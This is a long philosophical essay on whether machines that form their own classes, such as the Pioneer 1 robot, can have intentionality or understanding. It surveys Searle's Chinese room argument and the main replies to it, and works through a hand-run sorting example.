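# Understanding and intentionality in machines that form their own classes

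## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something. A belief about rain has it, and so does the word "rain". People have disputed whether anything inside a machine can have it, and whether a machine can understand, since at least the late 1970s, when some researchers in artificial intelligence began to claim that their programs understood English sentences. One common reason for doubt is that people supply the meanings. A programmer decides that one symbol stands for fever and another for headache, and the machine only moves the symbols about. This objection is less obviously strong against a machine that forms its own classes. A class is a group of inputs that a system sorts together and treats alike.

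One such machine was a Pioneer 1, a mobile robot with sonar, a camera, a gripper and a bump switch, which researchers at the University of Massachusetts used in the late 1990s. A program grouped similar stretches of the robot's sensor readings. *Continuous Categories For a Mobile Robot* (Rosenstein and Cohen, 1999) shows the average of seven occasions when the robot bumped into a wall, giving its speed, its sonar distance and the state of its bump switch over five seconds. When new readings match that average, the robot can predict that the switch will soon go off. Nobody told the robot what a wall is, and the program's name for the group is an arbitrary symbol.

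It is unclear whether the group stands for walls. All seven members came from walls, but they also came from things that stop the robot and from moments when the bump switch closed, and nothing so far favours walls over those. It is also unclear for whom the group would stand for anything. The researchers look at the curves and see a wall, but Rosenstein and Cohen warn that labels such as "graspable" and "immovable" mean something to people and might as well be arbitrary symbols to the robot. On their account, any meaning the groups have for the robot comes from the predictions it can make.

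In *Natural Semantics for a Mobile Robot*, Cohen and Beal (1999) make two claims that are hard to reconcile. They write that the robot "has no concept of wall" and does not represent a collision as one thing doing something to another. Yet they end by claiming that the token "wall" has a meaning for the robot that is tied to its own experiences with walls. This second claim comes in a summary of a system they had only started to build, so it may be partly a statement of aims. Whether the two claims conflict depends on how much "concept" and "means" are taken to require.

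### Classes, aboutness and understanding

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the robot has classes of its own, whether those classes are about anything, and whether the robot understands anything. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

Whether a system has its own classes is the easiest question to settle, because one can check in the program who fixed the groups. A statistics package that splits a table of numbers into clusters passes this check, but few people would conclude that it understands what the numbers measure. Cohen, Oates and colleagues give a similar example in *Robot Baby 2001*. A regression program finds that one variable rises with another, but it takes a person to know that the variables are daily temperature and ice-cream sales.

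The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates two questions about aboutness: what makes a state a representation at all, and what makes it represent one thing rather than another. On the first question, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on mental representation observes that onlookers can read a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree reads them, so they represent nothing to the tree. The Pioneer's own program, by contrast, compares new readings with the stored average and uses the match to make a prediction, so the machine contains at least a candidate user of the average. This doesn't settle the second question, whether the average represents walls, obstacles in general, or a coming change in the bump switch.

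As for understanding, the word has at least three senses, and a good deal of the quarrel over machines comes from moving between them.

People sometimes use "understand" to mean competent performance, as when they say that a chess program understands chess because it beats the world champion, or that a robot understands walls because it avoids them. They can also mean that a system has states with the right content, such as a state in the robot that stands for the wall as a solid thing in the way. Or they can mean a conscious grasp of meaning, like the one a language student has when a foreign sentence stops being noise and makes sense. Consciousness here is phenomenal consciousness, which *Consciousness and Intentionality* (Mendelovici and Bourget 2022) describes as the felt, "what it's like" aspect of mental states.

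A program can perform well in conversation without its words having any content for it. Eliza, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, kept up typed conversations by matching the form of sentences. Cohen and Beal imagine a user complaining to such a program that it never takes out the trash. A rule turns any sentence of the form "You never X" into an offer to do X, so the program offers to take out the trash and answers "Ok" when the user accepts. It doesn't take out the trash, and it wouldn't even if it were connected to a robot, because nothing in the program links the words to trash.

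Content can also come without much competence. A patient who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles is badly wrong about arthritis and will draw poor conclusions from that belief. But it is still a belief about arthritis, which is why it is wrong. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses this example to show how misinformed a thinker can be about a thing and still be thinking about it.

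Reaching for a cup is an example of content without conscious grasp. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, describes a model of motor control in which the brain computes where the hand is, where the target is, and the difference between the two positions. At face value, the model has states about the hand and the cup, but the person reaching is aware only of the cup and not of the subtraction. Someone could also attribute consciousness without language understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that someone could hold that an elaborate robot had the consciousness of a dog but understood no human language.

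### Content, reference and error

Intentionality is the property of being about something, and has no special connection to intending to act. Franz Brentano, who brought the term back into philosophy in 1874, thought that "direction toward an object" distinguishes mental phenomena from everything else. The content of a state is what it is about and how it represents that thing. A belief that a cab is approaching is about the cab and represents it as approaching. Philosophers call the physical thing that carries content a vehicle, and the two differ much as the meaning of a sentence differs from the ink. The Pioneer's stored average is at least a candidate vehicle, and anyone can print it out and look at it, but that will not reveal its content, if it has any.

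Reference is the relation between a symbol or state and the thing in the world it picks out. Two states can refer to the same thing but differ in content. For example, ancient Babylonian astronomers had one concept for a body they saw in the evening and another for a body they saw in the morning, without realising that both were Venus.

A concept is a representation of a class that a system can use in inference, planning or speech. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts the building blocks of thoughts. A system can sort things into classes without having concepts of those classes. For example, English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as different classes of sound, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that they need not have any representation of /r/ that they can use in deliberate thinking. Many theorists also require that concepts recombine freely, so that anyone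 who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G.

The Pioneer does not meet that standard. It has a class of collisions but no separate item for the wall that it could use in another thought, such as that the cup is beside the wall. Cohen and colleagues concede that such averages do not denote anything and cannot be combined. They add that the averages support planning, which is one of the uses that mark a concept, so the case is not clear-cut.

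To misrepresent something is to represent it as what it is not. If a small fox causes Joan to believe that a cat is there, her belief is false. It can be false only because its content is that a cat is there, even though a fox caused it. Many philosophers regard the capacity for this kind of error as essential to representation. Smoke in a forest lacks this capacity, although it means fire in one sense of "means". *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that this natural kind of meaning never produces a falsehood, because smoke means fire only where there was a fire.

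It is hard to explain how a state can be mistaken. If a state means whatever causes it, then Joan's state means "cat or small fox", and she has made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who gave this difficulty its best-known form, called it the disjunction problem. A version of it arises for the Pioneer. Suppose the robot drives into a heavy crate and the program groups the record with the seven wall collisions. The program has misclassified the crate if the group stands for walls, but not if it stands for whatever stops the robot. The engineers can say which they had in mind, but that would settle only what the group means to them.

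The same worry lies behind the distinction between original and derived intentionality. The sign "%" means percent and a red octagon means stop because of shared conventions, so their intentionality is derived. Thoughts do not seem to need such conventions, and philosophers who accept the distinction say that thoughts have original intentionality, meaning that it does not come from an outside interpreter. The philosopher John Searle called it intrinsic, and he appears to have held that a state with it must be at least potentially conscious. If he was right, having content and being capable of conscious grasp are much harder to separate than the reaching example suggests.

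Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them; semantics is what the symbols mean. A logician can write rules for turning some strings of symbols into others, and later specify separately what the symbols stand for. Computer programs seem to work the same way. Given *p* and "if *p* then *q*", a program derives *q*, whatever *p* and *q* are about. Searle used his Chinese room argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook, to attack what he called strong AI, the claim that running the right program is enough for having a mind. The related symbol grounding problem is how symbols inside a system could have meaning for the system itself, and not only for those who read them.

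### How a machine comes by its classes

A programmer can write the classes into the machine. Expert systems for medical diagnosis used symbols such as "stiff neck", "headache" and "meningitis", connected by a set of rules. Cohen and Beal say that these symbols mean almost nothing to the system, and that this does not matter as long as the diagnosis is right. They write of such programs that "all meanings are our meanings". Only a person can check whether the results make sense.

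A person can also sort and label a set of examples, from which a learning program works out how to sort new ones. The program may find a boundary between classes that its makers could not have written down. Rosenstein and Cohen note that it is difficult to list the properties of a corridor or a doorway from a robot's perspective. But a person decided that there should be a class of doorways, and that person's labels determine which answers count as right.

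A program can also form classes without labels by grouping similar inputs, as the Pioneer's program did. It is then harder to say what a wrong grouping would be, because there are no correct labels to compare it with. People still choose the sensors and the measure of similarity, and in one version of the Massachusetts work they also divided the stream of readings into episodes by hand before the program grouped them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that with learned representations it is less clear whether the meanings reside in the minds of the engineers or in the machine.

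Finally, a system can form classes and then test them against later experience. It uses a class to make a prediction and revises the class if the prediction fails. This takes more than updating an average, which the Pioneer does with every new collision. Cohen and Beal give a simple example of such checking, though it involves a plan rather than a class. The robot sets out to approach an object, but turns its wheels in opposite directions and spins on the spot. Its own records show that the plan did not reach the goal, so no person has to point out the mistake.

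That matters for misrepresentation, because the standard of correctness now seems to come from the world and the robot's goals, without a labeller in between. But it is unclear how much this proves, since the immediate failure is in a prediction about sensor readings, and a robot might get every such prediction right without having any state that is about walls.

### Theories of content

Knowing where a class came from does not by itself settle what the class is about. That takes a theory of content, and the main families of theory differ over which facts count:

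- On causal theories, a state is about the things that cause it in the right way, so that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs bring them on.
- On functional or teleological theories, a state's content depends on functions that the state, or the mechanism that produces or uses it, acquired through selection or learning.
- On inferential-role theories, a state gets its content from its connections to other states of the same system, as a state might represent kiwis because of its links to "bird" and "flightless".
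- On interpretation theories, of which Daniel Dennett's is a prominent example, a system has states with content to the extent that an observer can predict its behaviour by treating it as having them.
- On consciousness-based theories, all original intentionality has its source in phenomenal consciousness, and Kriegel, in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, describes how things without consciousness can then acquire intentionality at second hand.

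## Searle's Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. The story never mentions eating, but most people would say the man didn't eat the hamburger, and the program should print the same answer if a user asks. It can do so because it contains a "script", a stock of information about what usually happens in restaurants.

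Schank's team wrote the scripts by hand, so these programs have no classes of their own. People decided what would count as a customer, a meal or a tip, and the programs receive no information from restaurants that could show those decisions were bad. If a programmer had written by mistake that customers tip when they are angry, the program would keep drawing wrong conclusions, and only somebody who knew restaurants could find the fault. The medical expert systems, with their symbols for "stiff neck" and "headache", had the same limitation.

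Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used Schank's work on story understanding as his example, though he thought that nothing in his argument depended on its details. He attributed to strong AI the claims that the programmed computer literally understands the stories and that the program explains how people understand them. He added in a note that Schank need not hold either claim. Schank used "understand" in a fairly modest sense in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant that his program could build a linked chain of causes representing what happened in the story. Searle wanted a bolder claim to attack, and he found it in Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote that computers understand in exactly the sense that people do.

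### The room and the first argument

Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and could not confidently tell it from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing. They then give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first, and a third batch with more rules, which tell him which Chinese shapes to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the shapes he hands back "answers" and the English rules a "program".

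After a while he follows the rules, and the programmers write them, so well that nobody can tell his answers from those of a native speaker. The people outside also give him stories in English and ask him questions about those, and from the outside his answers in the two languages are equally good. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones, even though he has done everything that a computer running the program would do.

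The narrow form of the argument is a reductio, which assumes a claim in order to derive something false from it. It goes roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, then some program would give an understanding of Chinese to every system that ran it.
2. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The story of the room supports the second premise, and a few critics have attacked the argument at this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Larry Hauser accused Searle of moving too quickly from "it seems to me that I understand nothing" to "I understand nothing", since the man might understand Chinese without being aware of it. Jerry Fodor argued in 1991 that the man is not really running the program, because in a real computer one symbol causes the next without a person in between. Searle replied that this was perhaps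 the most desperate of the "zillions of criticisms" he had met.

Neither attack looks strong. The man cannot say which Chinese word means hamburger, or even that the stories are about restaurants, so any unconscious understanding he has is very odd. As for Fodor's point, people ran programs by hand before they had machines to do it. In the 1940s Alan Turing wrote a "paper machine" for playing chess, a set of instructions in ordinary language that a person could follow without knowing the result was chess. It would be strange to deny that such a person was carrying out Turing's program.

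Searle is more careful about strong AI's other claim, that programs explain human understanding. He admits that he has not shown it to be false, since what he does when he reads English might also be symbol manipulation, only more of it. But he says that nobody has given the slightest reason to believe this, and that the example makes it look incredible.

### The systems reply

The first premise is about "every system that ran it", and it is not obvious that the man in the room is that system. According to the systems reply, he is only one part of it, much like the processor in a computer, and the understanding belongs to the whole, which also includes his rulebook, scratch paper and boxes of symbols. Supporters of AI had not been clear about what does the understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the title of Schank's 1978 paper attributes understanding to computers,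 while the body of the paper attributes it to the program.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head, and even leave the room and work outdoors. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of him.

Some of his opponents then say that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that the two have little to do with each other. Searle replies that they are not even remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle-squiggle" is followed by "squoggle-squoggle". He also thinks that the reply would attribute understanding to far too many things. One can describe a stomach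 as processing information, and in that sense it runs any number of programs, so it would count as understanding things if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough.

Searle's answer about memorising assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. This inference is not valid in general, because something can be true of a part of a person and false of the person. Jack Copeland gives the example of modules in a person's brain that solve tensor equations in order to catch a cricket ball, though the person may have no idea how to solve one. The original version of the room, in which the man memorises nothing, has the reverse problem, because it infers that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese from the fact that one part of it, the man, doesn't. Paul and Patricia Churchland observed that no neuron in a person's brain understands English, although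 the whole brain does.

Searle therefore needs a principle specific to understanding, something like the claim that if any part of a person understood Chinese, the person would too. As far as anyone can tell, that is true of ordinary people. But David Cole and Ned Block have both argued that a man who had memorised a complete Chinese-speaking program would be more like a case of multiple personality, with two persons in one head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Roger Sperry's experiments on patients with divided brains, which suggest that a single brain may support two centres of consciousness. If that is right, the principle cannot be relied on even for human beings.

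Searle's comparison of the two subsystems does not supply the missing support, because it assumes the disputed claim that the Chinese subsystem knows only that one squiggle follows another. The man has that knowledge, since he looks up the rules, but this does not show that the subsystem knows nothing more.

### Virtual minds

Supporters of the virtual mind reply take this further, saying that running the program might create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the man together with his papers, just as one games console can run two characters with different abilities. They do not claim that the man understands, either alone or together with his papers. Marvin Minsky suggested this reply in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, and Cole, Tim Maudlin, David Chalmers and Block later took up versions of it.

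Cole begins by noting how little Searle says about the conversation. Schank's programs could answer only a few questions about restaurants, but Searle means his conclusion to cover a program that could talk about anything. Suppose, then, that someone outside asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies will not describe Searle or reflect his memories or opinions, and none of his traits except his industriousness will help produce them. Cole also imagines a program that answers in Chinese and in Korean, with a different life story in each language, and with each respondent denying that it knows the other's language. He argues that if any minds are at work there, there are two, and neither can be the man running the program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole concludes that if the program creates an understanding of Chinese,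 the one who understands is not Searle.

The room's answers may suggest a speaker with different traits from the operator's, but that does not show that a second mind exists. A character in a novel can also have a different height and breakfast from the typesetter's, and nobody concludes that printing the book creates a second mind. Chalmers calls the operator a mere "causal facilitator" whose own state of consciousness is irrelevant to the system. That seems right, and it gives a reason to disregard the man's ignorance of Chinese, but it gives no reason to think that anyone else in the room understands the language.

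It is enough to damage the reductio, however. A supporter of AI can restate the first premise as the claim that running the right program creates understanding in something, without specifying what. Searle would then need a second premise that the program could run without anything coming to understand Chinese. The man's honest report that he understands nothing is very little evidence for that premise, though it is good evidence about the man himself. As Maudlin put it, Searle "has done nothing to discount" the possibility of separate minds existing at the same time. So the step from "the operator does not understand" to "nothing here understands" is invalid as it stands.

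Roger Penrose has tried to defend the step by imagining the whole population of India carrying out the program. He finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding would accompany their work without affecting anyone's consciousness. Many readers will agree, but the argument now rests on a judgement about plausibility rather than a simple proof.

Searle's better objection is that the systems reply begs the question. He says the only reason to posit a second mind is that the answers are good enough to fool Chinese speakers, and he was questioning whether fooling people is a sufficient test. He is right that the reply gives no independent evidence of understanding. But he set out to refute strong AI, and showing that his opponents lack evidence is not enough to do that.

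It also matters which sense of understanding is at stake. With Turing's paper machine, most people would be happy to say that something plays chess even if the person following the instructions has never heard of the game. So for competent performance, the inference from what the operator lacks to what the whole system lacks plainly fails. But Searle grants from the start that the room performs competently. He denies that it has states with content and, as became clearer in his later work, a conscious grasp of them. The chess example does not show whether the inference fails for those too.

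### Whether a running program is only syntax

In 1984 Searle gave the argument a more general form:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax is not enough to produce semantics, and does not amount to it.

Searle concluded from these premises that no program is sufficient by itself for a mind. He used the Chinese room to support the third premise, since the man seems to have all the syntax and none of the semantics. If something in the room other than the man did understand, the room would instead be a counterexample to that premise. Searle could still support it by pointing to formal logic, where symbols mean nothing until somebody specifies a meaning for them.

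Critics mostly accept that syntax alone does not give a formula on paper meaning, but they dispute whether a computer running a program is like such a formula. Daniel Dennett notes that a program lying on a shelf cannot even add. When the machine runs, voltages cause other voltages, and nothing inside it reads symbols and then looks up a rule for their shapes, as the man in the room does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, on this view, a computer may have to get to semantics from causes and effects rather than from syntax.

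Margaret Boden argued in 1988 that because a program makes a machine do things, it has "a toehold in semantics". For example, an instruction to store a number in a certain place is connected with that place, while the man's squiggles are not connected with anything. Sloman had made a similar case in 1985, and John Haugeland later claimed that a processor must in some sense understand the commands it carries out. But this toehold may only connect some of the symbols in Schank's program with memory locations and operations. It does not connect "hamburger" with hamburgers. Boden thought that a robot might have the causal powers to make that second connection, but this is a different reply to Searle and requires a different machine.

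Chalmers answered Searle with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Chalmers argues that the mistake is to ignore the difference between a recipe and carrying it out. A recipe determines what a cook does with real butter and flour, and a program likewise determines how a real machine behaves.

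The parody shows that Searle's premises support a conclusion about running programs only if he reads "programs by themselves" very narrowly. But Searle can reply that a cook who followed the recipe with sand would not get a cake. He held that the only causal power a program has of its own is to produce the next step when the machine is running. On his view, a machine owes anything else it can do to its material. The same program could run on a different material that lacked the power, and strong AI is supposed to hold for every material.

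The two sides disagree about whether understanding depends on the material, as crumbliness does, or only on how the material is organised, as playing chess does. On the second view, a good program will organise any suitable material in the right way. Searle says that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet and asks why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. The comparison is persuasive only for someone who already thinks that understanding, like rain, depends on the material.

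In the 1990s Searle added a more radical objection: being a computer is not a physical fact about an object but depends on someone interpreting it as one. Given a clever enough interpretation, the molecules moving in a wall could count as running the word processor WordStar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers, Block and Haugeland reply that a computer would have gone through different states if the user had pressed a different key, and the program describes those states too. Nothing similar is true of the wall. Their reply also weakens Searle's remark about the stomach, since no interpretation fixed in advance will make a stomach give the right answer to a new question about hamburgers.

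### Intuitions and other minds

Block complained in 1980 that the argument's force comes from an intuition that certain things do not think, and that science sometimes has good reason to override an intuition. Dennett called the room an "intuition pump". He also worried about speed, because a man with a rulebook might take a very long time over one answer, and a creature that slow could not look after itself in the world. Maudlin, however, saw nothing in the idea of thinking or consciousness that requires speed, and Searle's claim is in any case about understanding, not speed.

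The Churchlands gave the complaint its best-known illustration in 1990. In it, a sceptic doubts James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The sceptic moves a magnet around in a dark room, sees no light, and declares that Maxwell was wrong. Steven Pinker explains that moving a magnet by hand makes waves far too slow for anyone to see. The Churchlands conclude that someone who finds nothing in a slow, simplified version of a process may only be learning about the limits of his own imagination.

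Searle replies that it is a plain fact, not an intuition, that he doesn't understand Chinese. This is a good answer about the man, but his critics are challenging the claims that the man and his papers together understand nothing, and that no second mind appears when he memorises the rules. The luminous room analogy, though, shows only that the sceptic might be wrong. Physicists can explain and measure what changes when the magnet is waved faster, but nobody has a comparable theory of how more speed or more rules would turn symbol manipulation into understanding.

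Another reply is that people judge one another by behaviour. If good answers are enough to show that a stranger understands Chinese, it seems unfair to ask more of a machine. Searle answers that the question is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. He thinks the room shows that he must be attributing more than computation and output.

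That answer relies on the room having shown this, which the systems reply disputes. It also leaves Searle with a difficulty about creatures unlike us. He says that people credit dogs and monkeys with mental states partly because their behaviour makes no sense otherwise and partly because they are made of similar stuff to us, with eyes, a nose and skin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what he would say about visitors from another planet who talk sensibly but have an unfamiliar biology. It also argues that if something could behave exactly like a person who understands without understanding anything itself, natural selection could not have favoured one over the other, and it is hard to see why real understanding would have evolved.

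### Intrinsic and as-if intentionality

People talk about machines as if they had minds. They say that a door knows when to open and that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. Searle's explanation is that people extend their own intentionality to tools by metaphor, because tools are extensions of human purposes. He later called this as-if intentionality and contrasted it with intrinsic intentionality, which a thirsty person has when she wants water. In his view, as-if intentionality is not a kind of intentionality at all.

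Words really do have meanings, but their intentionality is derived. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *speech acts and intentionality*, Searle held in 1992 that the meaning of words rests on the intrinsic intentionality of the mind or brain, which is biologically more basic. A computer's printout can have meaning in this derived sense because people read it, but Searle takes the claim that the computer itself knows what it has printed to be a metaphor. This account fits Schank's program well, since the people who wrote the scripts and read the answers supply everything that its symbols are about.

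Dennett rejects Searle's contrast between original and derived intentionality, and holds that all intentionality is derived. On his account, to say that something has beliefs and desires is to adopt the "intentional stance" towards it, which means predicting its behaviour by working out what it would do if it had certain beliefs and aims. Someone playing against a chess computer does this when she expects it to protect its queen. She could in principle trace the electrical currents instead, but that would take too long to be useful during a game. If the predictions work, the computer is an intentional system, and Dennett thinks there is no further fact about whether it really has beliefs. He says the same of animals and of people, including oneself.

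Dennett also thinks Searle went wrong by confusing the claim that one cannot get meaning from syntax with the claim that one cannot get *consciousness* of meaning from syntax. The man in the room is certainly not conscious of what the Chinese means, but it takes a further argument to show that the symbols have no meaning for the system that uses them.

Searle had already objected to views of this kind in 1980. He argued that if the difference between things with minds and things without them depended on the observer, anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle holds that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this fact is false. He says openly that he asserts this without argument.

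A follower of Dennett can answer the point about hurricanes by saying that the beholder doesn't decide whether the intentional stance works, and that attributing desires to a hurricane doesn't improve weather forecasts. Thermostats are more awkward because the stance does work for them in a small way. Dennett has to say either that a thermostat has a very modest belief or that the difference is one of degree. Another of Searle's objections seems harder to meet. Treating something as having beliefs is itself a way of thinking about it. If every thought is about something only because an interpreter treats it so, the interpreter's thoughts need an interpreter too, and there is no obvious place to stop. Dennett can refuse to look for a first interpreter, but he must then explain how interpretation starts.

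Searle gives a biological account of intentionality. He says brains produce it in the way that other organs produce milk, and nobody expects to get milk from a computer simulation of lactation. He also says that a machine could think, since people are machines of a kind, and that Martians made of different stuff might have minds too. He treats whether some other material has the required causal powers as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll. But in the same paper he declares, without reporting any test, that stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are "the wrong kind of stuff".

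There could hardly be such a test, because Searle identifies the causal powers only by what they produce, and intentionality cannot be measured the way a botanist measures the sugar in a leaf. Boden objected that psychologists study how the brain carries information, and that its chemistry matters only because it makes this possible. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to every input just as the old cells did. The person would presumably keep talking as before. If Searle is right that the material matters, Pylyshyn wrote, the person would at some point "stop meaning anything by it", and no listener would notice. Searle could accept that result, or he could say that the chips might have the right causal powers. His argument does not rule that out, since it is only about what a machine has by virtue of its program.

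## The Chinese room with a program that forms its own classes

The input to Searle's room cannot change the rules or the classes that the programmers wrote into them. A program that forms its own classes does not have this limitation, and a simple one is short enough to work through by hand.

Suppose the man now receives slips of paper, each with two numbers on it. His new rule book has three rules:

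1. If a slip's first number is within 10 of the average first number in a pile, put the slip on that pile. Otherwise start a new pile.
2. Each pile predicts the second number that is commonest on its slips.
3. After every eighth slip, count each pile's failed predictions. If a pile fails on more than a quarter of its slips, divide it at the point that removes the most failures, halfway between the two nearest first numbers. Later slips go to whichever side of the cut they fall on.

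The first eight slips go like this:

| Slip | Where the man puts it | Average of that pile afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 0) | new pile A | 12 |
| (50, 1) | new pile B | 50 |
| (16, 0) | A | 14 |
| (54, 1) | B | 52 |
| (20, 1) | A | 16 |
| (46, 1) | B | 50 |
| (21, 1) | A | 17.25 |
| (13, 0) | A | 16.4 |

Every slip in pile B has 1 as its second number, so pile B predicts 1 and is always right. Pile A contains 12, 16, 20, 21 and 13. Three of these have a 0, so the pile predicts 0, which is wrong for 20 and 21. Two errors out of five is more than a quarter, so the man has to divide the pile. All the slips with a 0 are at 16 or below and both slips with a 1 are at 20 or above, so he divides it at 18. He now has three piles, and their predictions are correct for every slip.

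This is less impressive than it sounds, because he chose the cut to fit these same eight slips. Only new slips can really test the piles. But if the next one is (14, 0), the man can predict the 0 before he reads it, using a class that nobody gave him.

The people outside have a robot. The first number is the brightness of a patch in its camera picture. The second is 1 if the robot's gripper closed on an object when it reached for that patch, and 0 if it closed on nothing. The man has discovered that reaching for the darkest patches is useless. He doesn't know that there is a robot, but he has formed some useful classes and corrected one of them, as some real robots do.

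### What the man has learned

The man has learned that slips with a low first number usually have a 0. This is a belief about slips, and a new slip could show him that it is wrong. But he is a person who could already think about slips of paper before he came in. A computer running the same rules would make the same piles, and the example gives no reason to think it would believe anything about slips. The man's ignorance of the gripper proves just as little about the whole arrangement of man, rules and piles, for the reasons given in the systems reply.

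Suppose a second man, in another room with the same rule book, receives the same eight slips from a gardener. The first number on each slip is the moisture of some soil, and the second is whether a seed sprouted in it. He makes the same piles and the same cut at 18. The same sorting has now produced piles connected with grippers in the first room and with soil in the second. So if either set is about anything outside its room, that can't be due to the sorting alone and must depend partly on where the slips came from.

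Many of Searle's opponents would accept this. In 1981 Hilary Putnam argued that a brain kept in a vat, with a computer feeding signals to its neurons, could not wonder whether it was a brain in a vat, because its words "brain" and "vat" would not refer to brains or vats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view that meaning depends on connections with the world became widespread, but Searle resisted it and continued to see meaning as subjective and connected with consciousness. On a view like Putnam's, the facts about the robot and the gardener could determine what the two sets of piles are about, but for Searle they do not, because neither man was aware of them.

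### The robot reply

In 1980, Searle had already considered putting the computer inside a robot. Some people he met at Yale had suggested a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, which could walk about, hammer nails and do something like perceiving. They said that, unlike Schank's computer, it would have genuine understanding. The idea is appealing because most people know what a hamburger is from having seen or eaten one, or at least from relating it to other things they have seen and eaten, and a robot might learn in the same way.

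Searle points out that this reply gives up the claim he was attacking, because it admits that cognition takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out make the motors move the robot's arms and legs, but he doesn't know this and is still matching shapes to shapes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the camera's output reaches the man as binary digits on a ticker tape, which only gives him more work to do.

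The slips are a short ticker tape of this kind. The man uses the second number to check his classes, but this gives the slips no advantage over Searle's tape, because the 1 or 0 is only another mark on paper. When a prediction fails, he learns that two numerals don't match, and he is no closer to the idea of a gripper.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends Cole's point about the conversation to the robot. If asked in Chinese what it can see, the robot might answer "My old friend Shakey", while Searle, if telephoned in English, would complain about seeing the same four walls. If the robot went on a rampage through Tokyo, nobody would think Searle guilty. As before, this shows that Searle is the wrong person to ask about understanding, but it doesn't establish that another mind is present.

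Searle agrees that if a robot behaved just like a human being, people who knew nothing more about it would find it irresistible to credit it with intentionality. He thinks that once they learned that a man inside was following rules for symbols he didn't understand, they would regard the robot as an "ingenious mechanical dummy". They would no longer need beliefs to explain its behaviour. Georges Rey disagrees. He describes a "modest mind", a computational system that perceives, makes inferences, decides what to do on the basis of its goals, and translates Chinese into its own internal representations and back. He argues that explaining what it does would require attributing to it the same states as to a normal Chinese speaker.

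Rey seems right that knowing the mechanism does not by itself make the other explanation redundant. A complete account of somebody's neurons would explain why her arm moved, but nobody would conclude that she had no reason for moving it. Still, the man with the piles is far from running a modest mind, because the piles only produce predictions and no goal is involved.

Selmer Bringsjord and Ron Noel think that robots help Searle. In his review of a 2002 collection of essays on the Chinese room, the computer scientist William Rapaport describes their "zombanimals", real robots that are supposed to behave as animals do without being conscious. Bringsjord and Noel argue that a man in the room with all of such a robot's equipment would appear to see things with understanding but clearly would not. Rapaport questions the word "clearly", because the equipment needed to give that appearance might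 turn out to be the same as the equipment needed for actually seeing with understanding.

### Fodor and the man in the middle

In *Searle on what only brains can do* (1980), Jerry Fodor accepted that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. But he thought a computer could have beliefs about the world if the world affected it in the right way, and that a route through a man sitting in the robot's head was not the right way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objected that Searle had inferred from "the little man is not the right causal connection" that no causal connection would do. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connection was.

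In the sorting example, light falls on the camera, a device prints a number on a slip, and a man reads it and walks over to a pile. A circuit that drops the slips into trays could replace him. Fodor can say that the trays might be about bright patches even though the man's piles were not. But it is hard to see why the change should matter so much if the circuit does only what the man did.

A case in the encyclopedia, given there for another purpose, makes this problem worse for Fodor. One of Otto's neurons fails, and surgeons replace it with an artificial one that Searle operates by radio from his room, following a program. If he follows it correctly, the rest of Otto's nervous system carries on as before. It would be strange if Otto could no longer think about his breakfast because one of the signals now passed through Searle. So a man in the middle does not always break the connection.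 Fodor could reply that Otto still has all his other neurons, while the man in the robot does everything. That is a real difference, but Fodor would need a theory to explain why it matters.

Searle answered Fodor with a dilemma. Suppose that egg foo yung causes the Chinese symbol for egg foo yung to appear in the room. Either the man stays ignorant of this, in which case the cause has added nothing to his understanding, or the cause somehow teaches him what the symbol means. If it teaches him, then what matters is the state it has produced in him, which is something more than the symbol and its cause.

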